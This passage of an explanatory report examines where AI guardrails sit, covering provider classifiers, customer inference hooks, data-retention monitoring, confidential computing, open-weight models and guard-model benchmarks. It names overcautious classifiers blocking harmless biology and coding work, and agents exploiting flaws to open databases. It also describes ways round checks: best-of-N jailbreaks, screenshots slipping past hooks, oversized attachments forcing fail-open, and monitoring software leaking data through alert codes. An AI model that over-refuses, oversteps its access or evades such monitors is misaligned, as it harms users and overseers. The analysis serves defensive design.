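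The rule protects innocent users from the consequences of other users' misuse, but it also lets OpenAI link all of one person's requests over time, even without a name. It also relies on the developer's honesty, since a developer who wanted to hide a user could generate a new identifier for every request. That may be why OpenAI keeps the option of suspending the whole organisation. Resold access creates a similar problem, because a router like those that Liu and colleagues studied can make hundreds of unrelated users look like one customer. No provider can track a user who takes the next part of a project to a competitor.

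To link requests, a provider must also keep some record of them, which conflicts with promises to delete customers' data. For customers with such a promise, OpenAI adds checks that can block an individual request, sometimes in the middle of a reply.

### When staff read a conversation

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, explains that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then review them in context. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when it judges a risk of harm to others to be imminent and credible. A user doesn't have to name a victim, a method and a time for OpenAI to report the conversation.

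OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but the total alone isn't enough to confirm that. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them, or how the figure compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those details.

OpenAI pointed to a case in Brazil to support its claim. Police arrested a farmer, aged 36, who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian government. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, though a court might see this as a life saved. He was released after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay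 away from his son.

Few people would want a company to ignore a credible plan to kill a child, but finding one means screening everyone's conversations and letting staff read some of the most private. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts, illnesses and failing marriages, often because they don't want to tell another person. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages, and a former worker who felt she was reading people's diaries. More reviewers might reach dangerous conversations sooner, but they would also read more private conversations.

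OpenAI can respond in milder ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In a customer's application, OpenAI could refuse requests or suspend access, but it would usually have no parent to contact.

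### Models sold through cloud companies

Many businesses rent models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of dealing with the developer. A request may then pass through both the filters that the developer requires and those that the cloud company offers.

Fable 5's classifiers also run on other companies' platforms, but updates can arrive there later. When Anthropic released a more permissive biology classifier on 6 August, it updated its own applications and developer platform first. Its help page listed Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry as "to follow". Until Bedrock was updated, a student could get an answer from Fable 5 in the Claude app to a biology question that a university tool running the same model on Bedrock refused.

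Customers generally have more control over the cloud company's own content filters. The table lists the main settings the three companies documented in 2025.

| Service | What customers could adjust | What limited their choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | How severe hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content must be before the filter blocks it | Customers needed Microsoft's approval to switch these filters off |
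| Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI | Thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, including turning them off | Google's block on child sexual abuse material stayed on |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The strength of filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | These filters were optional, but the model's own safeguards still applied |

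The adjustable settings mostly concern whether content suits its readers, which the customer can judge better than the cloud company. A publisher of crime novels needs descriptions of violence that a school would block, and a team that moderates hate speech has to give the model hateful text. Neither needs to switch off a filter for child abuse material. Cloud companies can reasonably let customers decide what suits their readers while keeping a few prohibitions for everyone.

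The arrangement also weakens the developer's ability to connect requests across customers. Microsoft said in its documentation in 2025 that OpenAI could not access the prompts of customers who used its models on Azure. If someone divided a project between ChatGPT and an application on Azure, OpenAI and Microsoft would each have only one part and might not recognise the whole. That separation is an advantage for the employer worried about a confidential contract.

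### One setting for every customer

If a model provider sets a bad rule, it affects everyone who uses the model, and few of them can correct it. The same mistake at a hospital's gateway inconveniences only that hospital.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately let its classifier block more harmless requests than it had for earlier models. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could offer the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for a better classifier. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to weaker models. Users could then get help from Fable 5 with lab results and school biology, but requests about professional research in areas such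 as virology still went to Opus 5.

Programmers had a similar experience in July. Anthropic admitted that the classifier it added after Amazon's report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A jailbreak found by one company thus made the model less useful for programmers everywhere. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says this version allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code and still blocks the same risky requests as before.

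A model provider's fixes reach as many customers as its mistakes do. Once Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise Amazon's technique, its customers did not have to write a rule or install an update. A vulnerability in thousands of separate applications might have taken months to repair, and some developers would never have fixed it.

Central control can make a model safer to release, but it also makes the provider's claims about the model harder to check. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld unpublished prompts because Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days.

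Some rules are mainly about whose judgement prevails, rather than about preventing mistakes. OpenAI says its new limits on what ChatGPT tells users about past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A historian who wants to reconstruct an attack will get less detail than before, even if the facts are in published books. OpenAI is reasonably concerned about people who study such attacks to imitate them, but its limits also override historians' judgement.

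Anthropic's classifier against building rival models is harder to separate from the company's commercial interests. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The system card justifies enforcing this rule with a classifier on safety grounds, because Claude might otherwise speed up developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also protects Anthropic from competition, and Anthropic decides which requests break it. Anthropic says the classifier is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Researchers it blocks can send feedback, accept an answer from Opus or use another provider.

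## Can providers and customers divide the work of checking prompts?

A company knows which of its contracts are confidential and which employees may work on them, while a model provider has a better chance of recognising a cyberattack spread over hundreds of requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced ways for provider and customer to share the checking. With Anthropic's inference hooks, the customer judges each prompt and Anthropic enforces the decision. With two monitoring systems, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the provider's software looks for misuse and the customer keeps the prompts and replies.

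### How an inference hook works

Suppose the employee with the customer contract opens Claude through the company's Claude Enterprise account, attaches the contract and asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation, Anthropic holds the request and sends the conversation, including text extracted from the attachment, to an "AI security server" that the company or its security vendor runs. That server examines the text and replies "allow" or "deny", and the model starts work only if the reply is "allow".

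Once the customer has created a secret key, Anthropic signs each of these messages with a short code computed from the message and the key. The customer's server repeats the calculation, and a match shows that the message came from Anthropic and that nobody altered it on the way. Without this step, a stranger who found the server's address could send it invented conversations to learn what it blocks.

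If the server denies the request, the employee sees the server's reason, followed by a standing message from the company's administrators with information such as whom to ask for an exception. The reason can be up to 500 characters long, according to Levi (2026) in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, a review written for a security vendor. Levi recommends using that space to tell employees what to remove, because employees who see only a policy number will go to the help desk.

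According to Levi, the server also receives a user ID and, when available, the employee's email address. The company can use these to look up the person's department and let its lawyers send contracts that its sales staff may not. A general-purpose filter at the provider can't apply such a rule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also let customers configure filters for their AI services, but the provider's software evaluates the prompt, whereas an inference hook lets the company run any code on the conversation.

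Anthropic launched the feature in beta on 5 August 2026 and made it generally available in November. It covers Claude on the web, on phones, in Slack and in Claude Code, and requires no installation on employees' devices. Employees therefore can't avoid it by changing browsers or editing a settings file, as they sometimes can with the hooks that run on their own computers. They can still get around it by using a personal account or another company's chatbot.

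The hook also works on agents. When an agent reads a web page, the page's text goes back to the model in a new request. The company's server receives that request first, so it can stop a hidden instruction before the model reads it. If the "Validate tool calls" setting is on, Anthropic also sends the server the actions the model proposes before any of them runs. The server gives one verdict for all the actions in a reply, so if the model proposes to check a calendar and email a competitor, the server has to block both to stop the email.

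The delays from these checks accumulate over a task. If an agent calls the model 40 times and the company's server takes 200 milliseconds to answer each time, checking the prompts adds 8 seconds. Checking the proposed actions as well could double that.

### A blocked prompt has still reached Anthropic

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), which announces the beta, promises to block unapproved content "before it reaches Claude". "Claude" here means the model, so the contract still reaches Anthropic, though a reader could easily assume otherwise. Before the employer's server decides whether to block the contract, the laptop has already sent it to Anthropic's servers, where software has extracted its text.

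A denial does not delete the contract either. The hook system stores only records such as verdicts, times and request identifiers, but the Claude product the employee is using stores conversations under its own retention rules. Anthropic says that a blocked message on claude.ai stays in the conversation.

An employer who doesn't want Anthropic to have the contract therefore needs a check on the laptop or at a gateway. A hook suits an employer who accepts Anthropic as a supplier but wants to limit what the model does with certain material. For example, the customer may allow outside suppliers to store its documents but forbid anyone to process them with AI. A hook can also keep the contract away from an agent that might copy it into an email or a search query.

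The blocked message also causes problems for later requests, because each one includes the whole conversation. If the employee apologises and asks something harmless, Anthropic sends the contract to the company's server again, and a server that checks the whole conversation will deny that request as well. The employee has to edit the original message and remove the attachment, or start a new chat. In Slack, the employee must edit or delete the message before restarting Claude, because the new session rereads whatever is still there.

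The company could avoid this by checking only the latest message, but Levi advises against it. Instructions hidden in a document or web page arrive in the results of the agent's tools, and a server that checks only what the user last typed will miss them.

Checking the contract also means sending it to another server. If a security vendor runs that server, the vendor receives the conversation and the employee's identity. The server doesn't have to block anything. Anthropic suggests that companies could use the hook to archive every conversation while always answering "allow", to measure how staff use Claude, or to enforce working hours. Without a warning, employees may not know that their employer is archiving their chats.

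### What the hook does not check

The company's server examines what goes into the model, but not the reply before the employee reads it. If the employee continues the conversation, the reply becomes part of the next request and the server can examine it then, but the server never receives the last reply in a conversation. A school or hospital that worries about harmful answers would need another check.

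Anthropic sends the server the text extracted from attachments, but never the image or file itself. If the employee attaches a screenshot of the contract, the server won't receive the words in it. Attaching a screenshot takes no technical skill, and people often do it simply because it's convenient.

The hook also doesn't cover software that calls Claude through Anthropic's developer platform, or Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. The hospital's drug information tool would normally use one of these routes, so the hospital would still need a check in the tool or at a gateway. The hook also misses model calls from some services that Anthropic runs for a company, such as automatic code reviews on GitHub. Anthropic warns that a small share of tool calls in voice mode doesn't reach the customer's server, and advises customers not to rely on hooks alone.

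A hook can only allow or deny a whole request, whereas a gateway can black out a customer's name and let the rest of the contract through. Levi expects companies to end up with either lenient rules or frustrated staff, since a single paragraph can block a whole 40-page attachment.

Administrators can narrow the coverage further by exempting people in certain roles, inspecting only a percentage of requests, or using a "shadow mode" that records verdicts without blocking. But if a company starts by inspecting 5% of requests and forgets to raise the figure to 100%, the other 95% will go unchecked while its staff believe the rule is in force.

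### Timeouts and the circuit breaker

Anthropic waits 5 seconds for a verdict unless the customer sets another limit. In August, Levi reported that customers could choose anything from 1 millisecond to 10 seconds, and that the limit covered the whole exchange, including connection time. If no valid verdict arrives, Anthropic fails open or closed, as the customer has chosen. The default during the beta was to fail open, so a customer that kept the default settings would let unchecked prompts through whenever its server was too slow.

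When the server keeps failing, a circuit breaker stops Anthropic from contacting it, and Anthropic applies the company's failure setting to every request. During a long outage, a company that fails open has no inspection, and one that fails closed has no access to Claude. In the first version, an administrator had to turn the checks back on. By late November, Anthropic resumed them automatically once it detected that the server was returning verdicts again, so a company no longer went unprotected for weeks because an administrator forgot.

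Some failures occur only in long conversations. Anthropic sends up to 10 megabytes of text, but nginx, a widely used web server, rejects anything over 1 megabyte unless its operator raises the limit. Levi warns that Anthropic counts such a rejection as a failure. If the company fails open, its longest conversations go through unchecked, and an employee who discovered this could avoid the check by attaching a huge document. The company can fix the problem by changing one line in a configuration file, but someone has to test a very long conversation to notice it.

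### Zero data retention and its exceptions

An inference hook enforces the customer's own rules, so it doesn't protect against a customer who wants to misuse the model. To catch misuse, the provider has to monitor what customers do, which can conflict with a promise of zero data retention (ZDR). Under the older form of that promise, described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after returning the reply. Its servers still have to read the prompt, and its classifiers can still block it.

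Zero data retention agreements have many exceptions. They mostly cover developers' calls to the model, and exclude consumer accounts and the ordinary chat interface of Claude Enterprise. Some features also have to store data to work. If a law firm with such an agreement uses Anthropic's batch service to summarise 10,000 contracts, for example, Anthropic keeps the batch data for 29 days. Under the older arrangement, the firm can't rely on the software to reject features the agreement doesn't cover, so a programmer could use one and lose the firm's protection without realising it.

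Anthropic may also keep material when the law requires it, and it may store prompts and replies for up to two years when its automated systems flag a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for ZDR customers, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. Zero data retention therefore has exceptions, which customers have to read to find out what a provider may still keep.

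### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that on 2 April 2026 the company completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policy could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements could keep those agreements for other models, but had to accept retention to use the most capable ones.

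Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of threat as reasons for retaining data. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts may seem strong when each attempt is considered separately, but an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

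The other threat is a larger operation, such as espionage or data extortion, in which each step may look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

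The case for keeping whole prompts is stronger for these operations than for best-of-N attacks. The provider could notice 299 blocked attempts from one account by keeping a count and deleting the text. But a count of blocked requests won't reveal an espionage campaign whose requests all pass. Software can detect such a campaign only with some record of what the requests were about, and investigators may want to reread the original text if their first theory is wrong.

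By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could examine flagged material, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. After 30 days, Anthropic deleted everything except flagged material and what the law required it to keep.

This was still too much for many businesses, which declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Some evaluators withheld their private questions, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles. Banks and law firms also had to consider client confidentiality rules, which can restrict who may read a document, however careful the provider's reviewers are. They may also have to notify clients and change contracts when they add a company that stores such data.

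Stored data is also open to theft and court orders. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. A provider under a 30-day rule couldn't make the same argument.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But it called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

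### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's new system

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August 2026 that eligible business customers could keep ZDR on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which would let customers keep their prompts and replies on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the data on its own servers, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. With either option, automated software would look for patterns across related requests. If it found a risk, OpenAI would receive the category and severity of the alert but not the conversation.

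Anthropic changed course within two weeks and on 1 September announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which leaves the stored conversations in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design it, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention.

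That interim arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's claim in August that retention was essential. Anthropic may have judged that well-known banks were unlikely to attack anyone, and that it could accept the risk of stolen accounts for a few months. It was probably also worried about losing the banks to OpenAI. Both explanations are compatible with a real need for monitoring, but they suggest it was less urgent for some customers than the original rule implied.

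The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the system adds monitoring across requests to the existing checks on single requests. Prompts and replies go into the customer's own cloud storage, where automated software analyses them for signs of serious misuse. The software might detect, for example, a thief using an employee's stolen credentials to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks with Claude. It then creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from storage or through an API.

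The Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to look up the flagged conversations in its own records. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic. The alert may also concern an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to enter a database its user never asked it to open.

The systems differ most in who receives the alert and who can act on it.

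| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the prompts and replies | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form under an option in development | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to manage its own |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's automated systems, at a location that the preview leaves open | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services |
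| Who receives the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI its category and severity | The customer |
| Who can act on it | OpenAI can take enforcement action; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer investigates and reports back |
| Who pays | Not stated in the preview | The customer pays its cloud company for storage and data use; Anthropic charges nothing |
| Stage reached | Preview in August 2026, with a rollout planned for September | Public beta since 23 November 2026 |

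The storage may not cost much. If a company sends a million requests a day and each exchange takes up 20 kilobytes, 30 days of records come to 600 gigabytes, which would fit on one hard drive. Staff are likely to cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find people to work through the alerts. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a small law firm may have nobody who can tell a penetration test from an attack.

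EFS also takes away some features. Customers who use its zero-retention arrangement can't submit new batch jobs or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. If they encrypt the data with their own key, they lose a feature that forces the most capable models to answer in a fixed format. Some software needs that format to read the model's answers, so a developer might have to rewrite part of an application before the customer could use its own key.

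EFS does not eliminate retention either. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to treat where data is stored and whether anyone keeps it as separate questions. A bank that used to store no prompts now holds 30 days of them, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand from the bank. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has moved to the customer's storage, but Anthropic says it may keep flagged material for up to two years "even with ZDR", without stating whether this covers EFS. A customer with strict obligations should get the answer in its contract.

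### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS works best when the customer is a victim. A bank whose credentials have been stolen wants to know immediately, and its staff can compare the alert with records that Anthropic doesn't have, such as who was in the office that day. Sending the alert to the bank also makes sense if one employee is misusing Claude, unless that employee is the person who reads the alerts.

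But suppose a group of criminals sets up a software company and uses Claude to attack other businesses. An alert sent to that company goes to the attackers, who can ignore it and also use it to learn which of their methods the software detects. The businesses under attack, which need the protection, receive no alert.

Sending alerts only to the customer isn't enough when the customer is the suspect, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert or gives a false account of it. Anthropic does limit EFS to eligible organisations, and it can still block individual dangerous requests. Careful vetting would make a fake company less likely to get access, but it wouldn't help if an honest company later changed hands or its own managers broke the law.

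Because the customer controls the storage, a dishonest administrator could also try to delete records before the software analyses them, or withdraw the key that the software needs. The provider can respond by refusing service when data is missing. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention settings. A gap in the records would have to trigger the same refusal, because otherwise an administrator could avoid the monitoring by withholding data.

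OpenAI keeps more power in this situation, because it receives a limited signal and can restrict the customer without asking permission, but it has to act on very little evidence. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the service and 10 of them are attackers. If the software detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, OpenAI will receive about 109 alerts, only 9 of them about attackers. A reviewer who could read the conversations could tell the attackers from the innocent customers. With only a category and a severity, OpenAI might cut off many innocent customers or wait too long to restrict the attackers.

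OpenAI says customers can share relevant conversations to appeal or explain legitimate work. A security company might gladly do so to explain an ordinary penetration test, but a law firm may have no right to disclose its client's documents, even to clear its own name. OpenAI therefore can't treat a refusal to share conversations as a sign of guilt. It could ask for a smaller disclosure, such as a signed agreement showing that a server's owner had authorised the test, but some cases will depend on the conversation itself.

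In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the original dispute as being about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI was willing to hold the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. With EFS, Anthropic went further than OpenAI had in shifting this work to customers, who by default now handle both the alert and the investigation.

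Neither company's announcement explains how its system would connect requests from different customers. Without those connections, the provider would lose one of its main advantages over the other placements. The software could compare short summaries or alerts from several customers, but an alert exists only once something looks suspicious. An attacker could also avoid detection by waiting. With a 30-day window, the software may no longer have the first step of an attack when the second comes six weeks later.

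### What the companies have published

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. The paper matters because the preview doesn't explain how software can read data that OpenAI says it can't see, or who can change that software.

There is also little evidence that the systems work. OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's September announcement and Pogorelec's account of the November beta give no detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic did report such rates for the classifiers that check single exchanges. Comparable tests of these systems would be harder to run, because testers would have to stage whole campaigns over several weeks and hide them among ordinary traffic.

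To show why such monitoring might be useful, Pogorelec cites a real attack on roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in a September report. An AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This is good evidence that attackers spread their work over many requests, but it doesn't show whether EFS would have caught them or how many innocent customers it would have flagged.

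When DeepLearning.AI compared the two systems in September, neither company had published its specific criteria for calling behaviour unsafe or an independent audit of its design. Customers therefore had to trust the provider about what the software looked for and who could read its results.

### What confidential computing could prove

A provider's systems may still be able to read customer data even if the provider promises that its employees can't. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out, monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, wherever they are stored. A provider that controls this software could in principle change it to copy the conversations. A contract can forbid this and an auditor can check for it periodically, but the customer can't confirm that the provider is complying at any given moment.

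Confidential computing could give the customer better evidence. The provider could run its detection software in a sealed enclave like the one in the AEGIS router. The customer's key service would release the decryption key only if the software fingerprint in the hardware's signed statement matched a version the customer had approved.

The software could then decrypt the last 30 days of conversations inside the enclave, look for patterns and send out only a category and a severity. If someone at the provider added code to copy the conversations elsewhere, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. The customer would no longer rely only on the provider's good behaviour, but would still depend on the hardware manufacturer and on whoever examined the approved version.

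That examination would have to include the alerts, because dishonest software could hide customer data in them. Suppose each alert has one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. The 32 possible combinations can convey 5 bits of information. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so the software could leak the whole number in 11 false alerts. Limiting how often the software can send alerts would slow this down, and the customer could check each alert against the conversations.

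OpenAI has shown interest in this approach. Tetali leads its Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation (the signed statement about the software) can support strong safety checks without routine access by staff. He calls this an open area of exploration and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The August preview of Private Safety Processing doesn't say whether the system uses confidential computing.

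Providers sometimes need to update their classifiers quickly. Anthropic trained a new one within weeks when Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. If every customer had to examine and approve each new version, some would still be running the old one after attackers had changed their methods. Customers could let an outside auditor approve updates for all of them, which would be quicker but would require them to trust the auditor. The provider could also show its detection rules only to the auditor, since some customers may be attackers.

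Attestation also can't establish that the rules are good. A customer might have proof that a particular classifier examined its conversations and that only an alert left the enclave, but the classifier could still regularly mistake a virology lab for a weapons programme.

The proof covers only the software inside the enclave. The contract goes to the model before any monitoring takes place. If the model runs on ordinary servers, the provider could copy the contract there, even if it has sealed the monitoring software. To prevent this, the provider would have to run the model in an enclave too, along with every other program that handles the prompt on the way.

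## What guardrails remain when the model runs outside the provider's servers?

A law firm that doesn't want any outside company to hold its clients' contracts can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and run it on a computer in its own office. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model locally gives users direct control over both the model and the data. That control also lets them remove any guardrail.

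### Why the provider's filters stay behind

A provider's classifiers are separate programs that run on its servers alongside the model. Someone who downloads the model gets the parameters and usually some code for running them. The classifiers, the account records and the staff who review flagged conversations stay with the provider.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in two set-ups. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with its own filter. In the second, another company hosted Moonshot's official weights with no filter. The model also reasoned before answering in the first set-up but not the second, so the audit can't isolate the filter's effect, but it shows that changing the host is enough to lose the filter.

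The model's trained refusals remain in its parameters, although a little retraining can weaken them. The law firm can add its own checks in its application or at a gateway, as it could with a rented model. A criminal who runs the model can leave these checks out.

A developer can't fix the guardrails on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. After Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier for every customer. Moonshot can publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but people who have the old one can keep using it. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

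The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a test by US and UK government agencies in which a model had to break into a simulated company network step by step. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

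The gap is probably narrower for an attacker than these figures suggest. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluators switched off the safeguards around the closed US models to measure the models' full ability. An ordinary customer of those models has to get past the safeguards, while someone running Kimi K3 at home does not.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Developers also publish guard models, which are classifiers that an operator can choose to run alongside the main model. A guard model checks a prompt only if the operator's software sends the prompt to it, and removing that step may take one line of code.

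Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard come with a fixed list of harms. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which operators can treat as either safe or unsafe depending on how strict they want to be. It comes in sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and one version checks a reply token by token while the main model writes it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with 20 or 120 billion parameters, checks text against a policy written by the operator instead of a fixed list. For example, a hospital's policy might say that clinical staff may ask about toxic doses, that other staff may not, and that nobody may enter a patient's name. When a receptionist asks about paracetamol, the hospital's software sends the guard the policy, the question and the receptionist's role. The guard generates written reasoning about the rules and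 returns a verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as the number of the broken rule. If the hospital later decides to let receptionists ask, it can edit the policy instead of training a new classifier.

This flexibility is useful only if the guard follows the policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study led by TikTok's owner ByteDance, tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The guard had to list every rule the conversation broke.

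The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. In one conversation, a user on a deadline was collecting a named person's social media posts. The chatbot normally had to say that its guidance was not legal advice. The deadline triggered an exception that waived this rule but required the chatbot to tell the user to stop until a lawyer had approved the work. The third policy had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so the guard couldn't rely on what it had learned about safety in training.

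The table gives the share of conversations in which each model listed exactly the right rules. It includes GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, for comparison.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, whole policy at once | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
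| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The scoring is strict because a guard must judge every rule correctly. A guard that is right about each rule 94% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 16 right in only about 37% of conversations (0.94¹⁶). Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored close to that on the simplest policies. An operator who only wants to know whether to block a conversation would see better results, since these conversations broke five or six rules on average and finding one may be enough. The benchmark also has some errors. Language models wrote the policies and the answers, and human experts agreed with a little over 90% of the answers they checked.

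The drop in the second column is more worrying, because real policies have many exceptions. Asking the guard about one rule at a time helps a lot, but a 29-rule policy then takes 29 calls. In the test, each rule also came with the exceptions that affected it, which an operator would have to work out in advance.

Guards do better when they only have to separate acceptable from unacceptable text. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20B was right 91.9% of the time in one such test. The rival system averaged 87% over eight benchmarks, a 10% improvement on Llama Guard 4. The paper also identifies texts that the benchmarks had wrongly labelled safe, so small differences between guards may mean little.

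Newer guards have better reported results on written policies. The 8-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026) found exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases on its developers' own test, and did about as well when the policy had 51 to 100 rules. Those cases may be easier than SafePyramid's, so the two figures don't show which guard is better. A guard's score also depends on the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards by changing the policy so that the same picture goes from allowed to forbidden, or the reverse. One guard, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, scored 62.5 on one group of policies and 39.5 on another. Operators should therefore test a guard on their own rules before relying on published figures.

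### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since nobody can force an operator to run a guard, some developers try to build the safeguard into the model's parameters. They usually train the model to refuse, or disrupt its processing of harmful topics after it has learned about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can undo such methods with a few hundred retraining steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the parameters based on a batch of text. The retraining only has to bring out knowledge that is still in the model.

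O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological weapons at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data.

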